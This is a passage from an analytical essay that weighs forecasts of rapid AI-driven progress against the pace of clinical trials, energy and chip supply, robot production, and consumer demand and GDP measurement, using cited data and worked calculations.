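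Lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV, worked even better, but testing and approval took longer. In its first large prevention trial, none of the 2,134 women who received it became infected. The trial began in 2021 and reported in June 2024, and the FDA approved the drug for prevention in June 2025. This took almost four years, even though the drug had already passed its safety tests as a treatment. Only about 2% of women in the comparison groups caught HIV each year, so researchers had to recruit thousands of people and wait.

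Safety testing also sets a minimum trial size. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, cleared the skin completely in 35% of patients after 16 weeks, against 14% for a rival drug, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). About 70 patients per group would usually be enough to detect a difference that large, but Takeda's phase 3 trials of the drug included nearly 3,000 patients. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, about 3,000 people have to take the drug for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. That number is the same however effective the drug is. Regulators can accept less safety evidence when a disease is deadly, as they did for imatinib, but they have little reason to do so for psoriasis.

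### Where AI-designed drugs stand

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Zasocitinib is the closest, with a decision due in mid-March 2027, but people disagree about whether it counts. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and nobody has set a standard for how much of the work AI must do.

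| Drug and disease | What AI contributed | Test in people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Helped design the molecule | Phase 3, nearly 3,000 patients | Beat a rival drug; FDA decision due in 2027 |
| Rentosertib, lung fibrosis | Chose the target and designed the molecule | Phase 2a, 71 patients, 12 weeks | Lung capacity improved at the highest dose |
| REC-4881, inherited bowel polyps | Found a new use for an existing molecule | Small trial without a placebo group | Polyps shrank by 43% at the median after 13 weeks |
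| REC-994, malformed blood vessels in the brain | Found a new use for an existing molecule | Phase 2, 62 patients | Early signs of benefit faded; company dropped it in 2025 |
| BEN-2293, eczema | Chose the target | Phase 2a | Did no better than placebo |
| VRG50635, the nerve disease ALS | Chose the target | Early-stage trial | Failed |

The drug rentosertib is the best test of AI, because Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose its target and to design the molecule. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. These estimates are very uncertain because each group had fewer than 20 people. The plausible range for the change was 11 to 186 millilitres on the drug and −116 to 76 on placebo. The trial was mainly designed to test safety, and 12 weeks is short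 for a disease that develops over years. The result justifies a larger trial but does not yet show that the drug works.

Insilico took about 18 months to get from a target to a molecule worth testing, a step that often takes three or four years. It started the project in 2019, and the phase 2a results appeared in 2025. AI therefore saved perhaps two years at the start, and the rest of the schedule looks much like any other drug's.

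In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues published a count of trial results from companies that specialise in AI drug discovery. Of 24 AI-discovered molecules that had finished phase 1, 21 (88%) had succeeded. In phase 2, 4 out of 10 had succeeded, which is above the usual 29%, but a sample this small is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Bilodeau also reports an advantage in phase 1 that might not last in later trials.

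Getting more drugs through phase 1 saves relatively little money. At the costs and pass rates in the earlier table, companies spend about $1.2 billion on trials for each approved drug. Raising the phase 1 pass rate alone from 52% to 88% would cut this by only 11%, because more drugs would go on to fail in the later, more expensive phases. Doubling the phase 2 rate would cut it by 30%. AI already seems good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, but the larger gain would come from choosing biological targets that affect disease in people, and there is still little evidence that AI can do this.

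All these drugs also come from systems far weaker than powerful AI. Companies chose most of the drugs' targets before 2022, so we can learn little from their record about what the models of December 2026 could do. Unless trials become faster, nobody will know how well today's models choose targets until around 2030.

### Why slowing ageing is hard to test

Amodei's boldest medical prediction is that the human lifespan could double to 150 years. *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*, in Tom's Guide, quotes his reasoning that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, so another doubling in a compressed twenty-first century would be "on trend". He adds that some turtles live for 200 years and that drugs already lengthen the lives of rats.

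The trend looks different when measured in years instead of doublings. *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit … and Why That's Good* (Economics from the Top Down, 2026) notes that world life expectancy rose by about a quarter of a year per year in the twentieth century. If that continued, life expectancy would be 91 in 2100 and would not reach 150 until the middle of the twenty-fourth century.

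The earlier gain came from sanitation, lower infant mortality, antibiotics and the prevention of heart disease, according to the physician's website Peter Attia MD. A child saved from diphtheria may gain 70 years, but curing a 75-year-old's cancer usually adds only a few years before the person dies of something else. By common estimates, ending all cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy. Amodei accepts that slowing ageing is different from curing diseases, and says he is relying on the statistical trend here.

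An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years, so halving the risk at every age adds roughly eight years of life. Raising the average lifespan from 80 to 150 would require halving the risk almost nine times, to about one four-hundredth of today's level. Nothing known in biology rules this out, but it is a much larger change than the word "doubling" suggests.

The same rule explains why a trial would be slow. Imagine a drug that makes people age at half speed from the age of 70. After one year, those who take it are biologically six months younger than the rest, and their risk of dying is about 4% lower. In a trial with 5,000 people in each group and a death rate of 2% a year, about 100 people would die in one group and 96 in the other, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The drug would look useless for the first year or two. After five years, the yearly risk is 19%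 lower, and the benefit begins to show.

Researchers hope to use biomarkers instead. These are measurements that change with age, such as chemical marks on DNA. If a drug turned back a reliable biomarker within months, researchers could try many drugs in a decade. But they would first need a long trial to show that changing the marker makes people live longer. AI could help find better markers and use decades of stored blood samples to test how well they predict death, but the samples can't show what happens when a drug changes the marker. Amodei notes that people might double the human lifespan within his 5 to 10 years without yet being able to know it.

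### Why trials may remain the limit

The main reason to expect trials to stay slow is that scientists understand too little about the human body. Seven out of ten drugs that reach phase 2 fail there, after passing every earlier test. Genes back one another up in ways that are hard to predict. McCarty writes that about 40% of mice lacking an important gene, Akt1, died soon after birth, while the rest seemed entirely normal. As long as researchers are this uncertain about mice, regulators will want new drugs tested in people.

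Trials also need patients, and AI can't increase the number of patients. About 7% of American cancer patients join a treatment trial. If AI produced ten times as many promising cancer drugs and each needed a trial of today's size, 70% of patients would have to take part. Trials could be smaller for the drugs that turn out to have larger effects.

Many illnesses develop slowly. A drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease has to protect healthy people for years before anyone can tell that it works. If the first trial takes six years, no amount of intelligence in the second year will produce the result sooner. This is the one delay that Amodei's critics on both sides should be able to agree on.

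### How trials could get faster

The case for reforming trials starts with the time spent not testing anything. In March 2020, British researchers started the RECOVERY trial, which compared COVID-19 treatments in ordinary hospitals with very simple paperwork. By June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saves lives. Of the patients who took the drug, 22.9% died within 28 days, against 25.7% of the others. So a trial can clearly detect even a modest effect in about 100 days if thousands of patients take part and the outcome comes quickly. RECOVERY suggests that the organisation of trials matters just as much as how well a drug works, which is what Amodei mainly emphasises.

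Gene editing is a more radical example. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, for a rare and often fatal liver disorder. They used a CRISPR-based treatment designed for his particular mutation, which took them about six months to make. An ordinary trial was impossible with one patient, and the FDA has since proposed a way to approve such treatments based on a few patients and a well-understood cause. If regulators came to trust the method itself, they could treat each new version as a small change instead of a new drug. This would suit AI well, but it works best for diseases with a single known genetic cause, and most common diseases have many causes.

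American rules have already loosened in other ways. A December 2022 law removed the requirement to test drugs on animals before people, and in 2025 the FDA announced a plan to replace animal tests for some drugs with computer models and human cells. The same year, it began offering selected companies a review in one to two months. In early 2026 its leaders said that one convincing trial, instead of two, would normally be enough for approval. A two-month review would save a little over a year of the 10.5 years. Dropping the second large trial saves more money than time, because companies often run the two at once.

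Amodei also hopes that AI will make human trials less necessary by improving how well cell and animal models predict what happens in people. This would address a main cause of failure, and Scannell and Bosley calculate that even a modest improvement would be valuable. But researchers can only test a model's predictions by comparing them with results in people. They would therefore need more trials in the first few years of powerful AI, and fewer only later in the decade.

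Reform would help most where patients respond within weeks or months, as with infections, psoriasis and some cancers. Trials of about a year look achievable for these conditions, so several rounds would fit into Amodei's decade. For diseases that develop over many years, there would be time for perhaps one or two rounds, even under generous rules. A person who has leukaemia soon after powerful AI arrives therefore has much better reason to hope for a cure within the decade than a healthy 50-year-old has to expect proof that a pill will prevent dementia.

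## Check the physical limits: chips, power, factories and robots

Unlike drug trials, which have to wait for patients, most production has to wait for equipment. This includes AI itself, because every copy of a model runs on chips that need electricity and a building. An AI might design a better gas turbine in an afternoon, but a foundry would still have to cast the blades.

Amodei's "country of geniuses" therefore depends partly on construction. If it had three million AI copies, each running on the equivalent of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, it would need about 2.5 gigawatts (GW), the output of two or three large nuclear reactors. This assumes the same power use per H100 equivalent as in the largest AI data centre in late 2026. If each copy needed ten chips, the total would be 25 GW, more than the 15.7 GW that computers in the 99 large AI sites tracked by Epoch AI can draw in total.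 Later chips will do more with the same electricity, but a research effort big enough for a century of progress might need ten times as many copies.

### How long each kind of equipment takes

A shortage that lasts two years hardly matters to a ten-year forecast, while one that lasts ten years can decide it.

| What somebody has to build | Usual time | How fast supply is growing |
|---|---|---|
| Robot factory | One to two years | Humanoid shipments in July–September 2026 were 45% above the average of the two previous quarters |
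| AI data centre | Under two years from empty land | The power of the largest site doubles every ten months |
| Chip plant | Two to four years | The computing power of AI chips sold grows 2.5 times a year |
| Large transformer | Two to four years from the order | Little public data |
| Gas turbine | About five years from the order | GE Vernova plans to raise output by half between 2026 and 2030 |
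| Power plant with a grid connection (US) | 4.8 years at the median | The median was 5.5 years in 2025 |
| Mine | Over 15 years from discovery, about three of them for construction | Varies by metal |

The supply of chips is growing far faster than the supply of turbines. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that chip supply has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the latest year measured, because newer chips are better at the work agents require. Epoch AI found that in 2025 chip factories ran short of fast memory and of advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. They had enough processors, so another processor plant would have added few finished chips that year.

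The largest AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, at an estimated 1,246 megawatts (MW). The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives each estimate an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The largest site under construction in the ranking, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. If the record capacity kept doubling every ten months, it would pass 4,000 MW by then. The trend will slow unless some company starts and finishes a far larger site within 18 months, which recent building speeds make possible.

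### Electricity

Data centres are built faster than the equipment that powers them. Fortune (2026) reports that companies typically ask for power within two years but may have to wait years for full service or accept a provisional connection. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, the average wait for a 100 MW connection is seven years, according to Electrical Contractor.

New power plants also have to wait in a queue to connect to the grid. Plants that opened in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026), which says queues are improving, partly because of new federal rules. The queue is a poor guide to future supply. It held 2,061 GW of generation and storage at the end of 2025, but developers had built only 13% of the capacity that joined between 2000 and 2020, the American Public Power Association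 reports. Counting the whole queue could therefore overstate new capacity about eightfold.

Many developers want gas turbines because they run in any weather. GE Vernova had 116 GW under contract in July 2026 and could make about 20 GW a year, rising to 30 GW in 2030, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). At that pace, it will finish its current orders around the start of 2031. Argus' *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (2026) reports that its rival Siemens Energy is filling orders for 2030 and 2031. S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) gives an industry-wide delivery time of five years.

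Supply, not price, limits how many gas turbines AI companies can get. Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* reports a forecast of $600 per kilowatt for 2027, almost three times the 2019 price. At that price, turbines for a one-gigawatt data centre would cost $600 million, while the data centre itself costs tens of billions. AI companies can easily outbid other buyers, but doing so mostly moves turbines from one customer to another. Manufacturers could expand faster than they plan to, but they had too many factories for much of the past decade and would bear the cost of idle ones if the boom ended.

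Some companies are bypassing the grid with their own gas power. xAI opened a 140 MW data centre in 122 days by installing its own gas turbines (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI and Oracle ordered a 2.3 GW gas plant for a site in Texas. Data centres could also switch off when demand for power peaks. If they cut their annual use by 0.25%, equivalent to about 22 hours of complete shutdown, the existing American grid would have room for another 76 GW.

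That is close to what the industry may want. On current trends, American AI data centres could need 100 GW by 2030, compared with the average of 120 GW that all of American industry used in 2025. Ostrovsky thinks the country will probably manage to supply this, which is reasonable given the workarounds. A lack of electricity looks likely to delay particular sites by a few years but not to stop the growth of AI. Powering an industrial economy several times as large as today's would be a much bigger job than powering data centres.

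### What robots can do in late 2026

The world had about 4.66 million working industrial robots in 2024, 9% more than a year earlier, according to Inzonex's *State of Industrial Automation & Robotics 2026* (2026). The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) reports that factories installed 542,000 that year, more than twice the number ten years before. Most are fixed arms that repeat a programmed movement. They weld and lift reliably but can't walk to another building and fix a leaking pipe.

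Humanoid robots, which have arms and usually legs, are supposed to fill that gap. Nobody knows exactly how many of these robots companies have shipped. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates of 19,100 and 22,000 worldwide, and over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. Counterpoint Research, the source of the 22,000 estimate, counted another 16,000 from July to September.

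Forecasters have lately been too cautious about humanoid robots. In mid-2026 Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of Chinese shipments for the year from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*).

Shipments of humanoid robots measure production better than usefulness. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the recent growth, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. A robot that entertains visitors doesn't have to match a worker's speed. Humanoids have done real factory and warehouse work, but only on narrow tasks. In 2025, for example, robots from the company Figure loaded metal parts at a BMW plant, and Agility Robotics' Digit moved plastic crates in a warehouse in Georgia. Digital Watch's *Robotics industry sets out key trends for 2026* reports that humanoids still have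 to prove their efficiency in real workplaces.

Small differences in reliability decide whether a robot saves labour. A robot that handles an object every ten seconds and succeeds 99% of the time fails about 29 times in an eight-hour shift. If each failure takes five minutes of a person's time to fix, one person can look after only three robots. At 99.9%, the robot fails about three times a shift, and one person can look after about 30. Some makers already advertise 99.9%, but such figures usually come from one task in a prepared setting, while a plumber or a nurse meets a new setting several times a day.

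### The argument for a rapid industrial expansion

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson make the main argument for fast physical growth in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They suggest AI would first direct human workers. A person with little training might repair a boiler by following instructions through a headset, while AI planned the deliveries and the order of the work. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots, along with the factories and power plants they need. Hadshar and Davidson think this equipment could reproduce itself about once a year with existing physical technology, and that molecule-sized machines might eventually do so in days or weeks.

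They think AI-directed workers alone could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. That estimate seems too high. If the 62% of American workers in cognitive occupations all moved into physical work, the physical workforce would grow 2.6-fold, and each person would still have to produce almost four times as much as physical workers do now. Good instructions prevent mistakes and shorten training, but they don't make a bricklayer four times as fast.

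The case for robots that build robots is stronger, because a robot workforce can keep growing. It should also get cheaper with experience. Solar panels, for example, have become roughly 20% cheaper each time the total number ever made has doubled. Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, who both work at the research organisation Forethought, discuss doubling times as short as a week in its podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* They also suggest that authoritarian states might build faster than democracies. At present, chips and factories are concentrated in different countries. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. But China has around 2 million factory robots, over two fifths of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots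 Core of National Strategy* (2026).

### How to estimate a doubling time

The calculation starts with all the equipment needed to make a robot, including a share of the mines, smelters and power plants. The question is how long that equipment has to run before it has produced a second set. If all the new equipment goes straight into making more, then

doubling time in years = 0.69 × value of existing equipment ÷ value of new equipment made per year

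Equipment worth $100 billion that makes $50 billion of new equipment a year, after repairs, doubles in 1.4 years.

This assumes that new equipment starts work immediately. If every item takes three years to build, the doubling time rises to 2.9 years. Even with that delay, doubling could be faster, because firms can start many projects together. If the same equipment made $200 billion of new equipment a year, the stock would double in about a year and a half, though much of its output would be tied up in unfinished mines and factories.

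Damon Binder, a physicist by training, estimated the ratio for a whole economy from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. He said in an interview with Forethought that if labour were free, the economy could double about once a year, even on conservative assumptions and with heavy regulation. The estimate is useful because it is based on the materials and machines that industries use. Its weakness is that it assumes free labour, which would require robots that can do every physical job, and today's robots can do only a few.

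### From today's robots to a tenth of the physical workforce

About 3.6 billion people have jobs. If 2 billion of them do mainly physical work, a tenth of that group is 200 million. By the end of 2026 there are probably about 5.5 million industrial robots, and factories make around 600,000 a year. The table shows how long robots would take to match 200 million workers if none wore out.

| Starting point | Output doubles every year | Output doubles every three years |
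|---|---|---|
| All industrial robots, each replacing one worker | 7 years | 18 years |
| All industrial robots, each covering three shifts | 6 years | 13 years |
| Humanoids only, starting from 55,000 a year | 11 years | 29 years |

With annual doubling, industrial robots reach the target within Amodei's decade if powerful AI sets off the expansion immediately, while humanoids alone reach it about a year too late. With doubling every three years, reaching the target takes longer than a decade in all three rows. The growth rate matters far more than the starting number. Humanoid production is about a tenth of industrial robot production, but with annual doubling this gap delays the target by less than four years.

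Industrial robot installations took about ten years to double, which is slower than either column. Humanoid shipments have recently more than doubled each year, but they started from almost nothing, and most new products grow quickly at that stage.

The first row also overstates what robots can do, because it counts a welding arm as a general worker. Even so, robots would match only a tenth of physical labour by the end of the row. In the worked example with an elasticity of 0.5, making a tenth of the work free raises output by about 23%, equivalent to a decade of ordinary growth.

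### Which limits are physical and which are choices

Physical limits alone leave plenty of room for a century's worth of economic growth. People use about 20 terawatts of power, while the Earth absorbs around 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use rose 7.2-fold along with income, it would still be about 0.1% of that sunlight. But if energy use doubled every year, it would equal all the absorbed sunlight in less than 13 years.

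Land is not scarce at this scale either. Solar panels that supplied 100 GW on average would cover about 10,000 square kilometres, or roughly 0.1% of the United States. Metal supplies are harder to judge, because companies have usually mined the best deposits first. They can still mine lower-grade ore, but it takes more energy and machinery, so the metal becomes more expensive long before it runs out.

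Construction time is partly physical, since concrete has to set and a furnace has to heat up whatever the rules are. But most of the 15 years or more between finding a deposit and opening a mine is spent on exploration, studies, permits and finance. AI could shorten the studies, and governments could speed up the permits. The wait to connect to the grid also depends on both physical work and rules, since crews need time to build a power line, but the order in which engineers study applications is set by rules.

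Local opposition is a choice, and it blocked or delayed $64 billion of American data-centre projects between May 2024 and March 2025, according to the research group Data Center Watch. The opposition is often reasonable. Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply near xAI's first Memphis data centre after the company installed gas turbines. Wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest rose by 76% in the year to early 2026, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. If the number of factories doubled every year, they would affect many more neighbours.

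Finance also depends on choices. Investment in American computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Four more doublings would bring it to 22%, more than all private investment in the United States today. Epoch AI does not expect finance to be the next obstacle, but it finds that five of the biggest builders will soon spend more on equipment than their businesses bring in. They can borrow the difference as long as lenders expect the revenue to follow.

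Wartime production is the best evidence that priorities can change quickly. The United States made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, so output doubled each year on average. Shipyards cut the time to build a Liberty cargo ship from about eight months to six weeks. In 2024, China installed about 277 GW of solar panels, more than the United States had installed in total.

These cases show how fast output of one favoured product can grow, but a whole economy grows more slowly. American factories made more aircraft and tanks partly by ceasing to make cars. Real GDP grew by only about 15% a year over the four years, even though about one worker in seven had been unemployed in 1940. That is the fastest growth in modern American history, but it is well below the 22% a year required for a century of economic progress in a decade. A robot workforce might do better because it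 would not have to take labour from other industries, as the war effort did, but it would have to be built first.

### Extending a curve past its scarcest input

Projecting growth from two production totals can give absurd results, because two totals can't show whether production is speeding up. The Chinese company PrimeBOT made its 5,000th personal robot on 25 October 2026 and its 10,000th two weeks later, according to Zhang (2026), in *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. If its total kept doubling every two weeks, PrimeBOT would have made more robots than there are people on Earth by the following August. The same figures also fit a steady rate of about 360 robots a day, or about 130,000 a year.

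A company's rapid growth can also hide a limit on computing power. Epoch AI finds that the leading AI developers have increased their computing power faster than the world total, which they can do only by taking a larger share. A developer that started with 10% of the world's AI chips and increased its stock fourfold a year, while the total grew 2.5-fold, would own every chip in under five years. Its growth would then have to slow to the rate at which factories add chips, and spending on those chips is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

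Similarly, the supply of magnets for motors may limit robot production. Most robot motors use strong magnets made with rare-earth metals, and a humanoid needs perhaps three kilograms of them. The world makes roughly 250,000 tonnes of these magnets a year, and nearly all of them already go into cars, wind turbines, electronics and other products. If production grew by 10% a year and robots got the entire increase, the first year's increase would be enough for about 8 million humanoids.

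If robot output starts at 600,000 a year and doubles annually, there would be enough magnets for seven years, by which time factories would be making 77 million robots a year, not far below the number of cars. In the eighth year, another doubling would take output to 154 million, but there would be only enough magnets for 95 million. A forecaster who extended the curve from the first seven years, when production figures showed no sign of the shortage, would expect 1.2 billion robots to have been built in total by the tenth year, but the magnets would allow only about 500 million.

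Engineers would respond to such a shortage, for example by designing motors without rare-earth metals, though these motors are usually heavier or weaker. New magnet factories would probably open too, although China makes about 90% of the world's supply and restricted exports in 2025. A forecast of robot production therefore needs growth rates for both the robots and their scarcest part, and a date by which a substitute for that part could be ready.

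## Check who buys the output and what GDP records

Even if the chips, power plants and robots arrive on time, growth also depends on people wanting what they produce. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they call growth above 10% a year in rich countries "extremely unlikely" over the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline, which would roughly double incomes in 15 years.

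They stress that the uncertainty is enormous, though Moll has staked $40,000 on a related claim in the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Imas is almost certainly familiar with the technology, since Patel introduces him as director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind.

### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour. They argue that anyone who turns such a model into a forecast has to assume five things:

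1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever gets automated.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
5. Technology improves explosively because AI automates research.

They say all five assumptions have to hold, but the last one doesn't. If digital workers and robots are cheap enough, machines that build more machines could produce 15% growth without any new technology. The first assumption depends mostly on how fast organisations change. The middle three concern demand and damage, which most growth models leave out.

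### What happens when something gets cheap

Real growth is a weighted average. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, writes it for consumer goods as

growth = sum over all goods of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

Suppose people spend $10 of every $100 on legal and financial advice. AI cuts the price to a tenth, and they buy only twice as much. They now spend $2 on advice, which leaves $8 for other things, and the advisers who are no longer needed can produce those things. The last column repeats this price cut.

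| | Before | After one tenfold price cut | After a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of advice | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Amount people buy | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Share of spending | 10% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Gain in total real output | – | about 12% | about 2% |
| What 10% more advice then adds to growth | 1 point | 0.2 points | 0.04 points |

The first price cut, spread over a decade, adds more than a percentage point a year to growth. The second is just as great a technical achievement, but it adds only about 2% because people now spend so little on advice. About 70% of the first gain comes from the former advisers' new work, so most of that gain disappears if they cannot find any.

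If people bought 20 times as much advice instead of twice as much, its share of spending would double to 20%, and further progress in producing it would add more to GDP growth. This would require an elasticity of substitution above 1.

Lighting, for example, has shrunk as a share of spending. The economist Luis Garicano points out that lighting a home cost a day's wage in 1800, and that the real price had fallen by a factor of 40,000 by the 1990s. People use thousands of times more light than in 1800, but not 40,000 times more. A further tenfold fall in the price would hardly show up in GDP today.

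### Human service and scarce land

As goods became cheaper, Americans moved their spending towards services. According to Apricitas' *The Interpersonal Economy*, consumer goods fell from 40% of GDP in 1950 to 25% just before COVID-19, while consumer services rose from 25% to 45%. Rising incomes may have contributed more to this shift than falling prices. *What Will Be Scarce?*, a summary of another essay by Imas, cites research by Comin and two colleagues in which the effect of income is about three times that of prices.

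AI can provide many services, so the next shift would have to be towards things people value because a person provides them. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* explains that Imas expects this shift. People still watch human chess players, although computers have beaten the best of them for decades, and they pay for concerts when recordings cost almost nothing. Imas adds that people often want things partly because others cannot have them, a desire that more production can't satisfy. In his experiment with art, buyers stopped paying extra for exclusivity when AI had helped make the work.

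Land limits growth in a similar way, since nobody can make more of it in the places where people most want to live. If all incomes double, buyers bid up the prices of the same houses by the sea. A larger share of spending then goes on something whose quantity does not grow, and real GDP excludes the price rises.

Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who raise such objections seldom say how much growth would slow. The weighted average gives a rough answer. If automated goods grow by 30% a year and nothing else grows, total growth falls to 5% only once five sixths of spending goes to everything else. American spending took about 70 years to shift by much less than that, so demand for live music will not by itself hold back an economy whose automated part grows this fast.

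But the automated part may not grow this fast, because people have to want the goods. If the price of advice falls by 90% over ten years and people end up buying twice as much, the quantity grows by only 7% a year. The best reply from those who expect fast growth is that AI would also invent new products, which people would want in large amounts. Cars and air travel, for example, were such products, although people took decades to adopt both.

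### How falling wages could shrink the economy

The third assumption could fail if the people who want to buy things have lost their income. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas (2026) imagines an island with 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. When machines take over the fishing, the workers pick coconuts instead, and everyone can be better off. When machines pick the coconuts too, the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so the machines supply only 200 items, though they could supply 10,000.

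Imas turns the story into a simple formula:

output = baseline spending ÷ (1 − share of each extra dollar that people spend)

In a simple example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar of income, and owners spend 20 cents. If workers receive 60% of income, average spending is 62 cents of each extra dollar, and 38 cents goes unspent. With baseline spending, which doesn't depend on income, at 38, output is 38 ÷ 0.38, or 100. AI then cuts prices by 30% and workers' share of income to 5%. Average spending falls to 23.5 cents of each extra dollar, and baseline spending rises only to 40 because people already have most of what they want. Output drops to 40 ÷ 0.765, or 52, although the economy could produce far more than before.

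The result depends heavily on the figure of 40. If cheaper goods led people to double their baseline spending, to about 77, output would not fall at all, even with almost no wages. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, but people have kept finding new things to want for two centuries, and Imas himself thinks the full satisfaction of wants is a big assumption.

The formula also leaves out investment. Owners who do not spend their income usually lend it or buy shares, and firms can use that money to build things. Imas's version with investment starts with 15% of output going into new capital. After wages collapse, investment would have to exceed 50% of output to keep the economy at its old size. Interest rates would have to fall a long way to raise investment that much, and central banks can't cut them far below zero. If rates can't fall far enough, output drops to about 37.

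Robots that build robots could absorb half of output as investment for a while, although investing that much sounds unrealistic today. The boom expected under the fast view would then prevent the collapse, at least until owners began to doubt that anyone would buy what the robots made.

So far AI has added to demand. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that building data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3% compared with an economy without the boom, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Higher share prices, which make shareholders spend more, bring the total to about 0.6%. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation*, likewise find that inflation rises early in such a boom, because firms invest before they become more productive. For now, central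 banks therefore have to worry about too much demand. Furman warns that the boost to demand could reverse quickly if share prices fell, but that would be an ordinary slump, not the one Imas describes.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why companies might keep automating even when doing so ruins their own customers. Suppose a town has ten firms. A firm that replaces some of its staff saves $10,000, but those people then spend less, which costs the ten firms $20,000 in profit between them. The firm that automated bears only $2,000 of that loss, so it comes out ahead. If all ten do the same, each saves $10,000 but loses $20,000. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on automation to correct this. The problem arises only if displaced workers stay out of work for some time, so the argument describes a fast transition better than a slow one.

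Too little saving can also shrink an economy. In a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues, young people's savings from their wages pay for the next generation's machines. Software that lasts longer eventually reduces the need for programmers, which lowers wages, then saving, then the stock of capital. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting level. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, which leaves plenty of time to respond. In a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, annual growth is 11.7% or 2.2% depending on how saving responds to automation, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026).

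Imas concludes that AI will probably not shrink the economy. That would require machines to take over nearly all work, owners to run out of things to buy or invest in, and governments to do nothing. But he expects weaker demand to push growth towards the low end of current forecasts.

Governments could prevent most of this by giving people an income from capital. Imas favours a fund that owns shares and pays everyone a dividend, as Alaska's does with its oil money, and he would not let people sell their stake. In his example, workers would need about 57% of all income to keep output at 100, but they earn 5%, so the fund or the tax system would have to supply the other 52%. If the labour share fell only to 45%, as in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, a transfer of 12% would be enough. Rich countries already make transfers of about that size, but transferring 52% would need a different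 economic system.

### Cyberattacks

The fourth assumption is about the value that AI might destroy. In 2025, a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, which rates such attacks, put the cost to Britain at £1.9 billion, or roughly 0.06% of GDP. Reducing annual growth from 10% to 5% would take about 80 attacks of that size in one year.

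Even losses of 5% of output would slow growth only once. If they stayed at that share, the economy would go back to growing at 10% from a slightly lower level. To keep growth down, losses would have to take a larger share of output every year, or firms would have to become afraid to connect AI to their payments, factories and records. The second seems more likely, and it would look like slow adoption in the statistics. A single attack that disabled a country's power grid or banks for months would be far worse, but both camps leave such catastrophes out of their growth forecasts.

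### What GDP leaves out

GDP may also fail to show gains that people receive. It counts what they buy, so a free service adds almost nothing to it. Suppose a family that used to pay an accountant $300 now does its taxes with a free chatbot. GDP included the accountant's work but doesn't include the family's, just as it leaves out home cooking. Statisticians try to adjust prices for better quality, but they can measure a computer's speed more easily than the quality of a diagnosis.

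*What is Generative AI Worth?*, a Stanford working paper, estimates the size of the gap. The researchers offered American adults money to give up AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026, users wanted an average of $124.50 to do this. With 115 million users, this comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in 2025.

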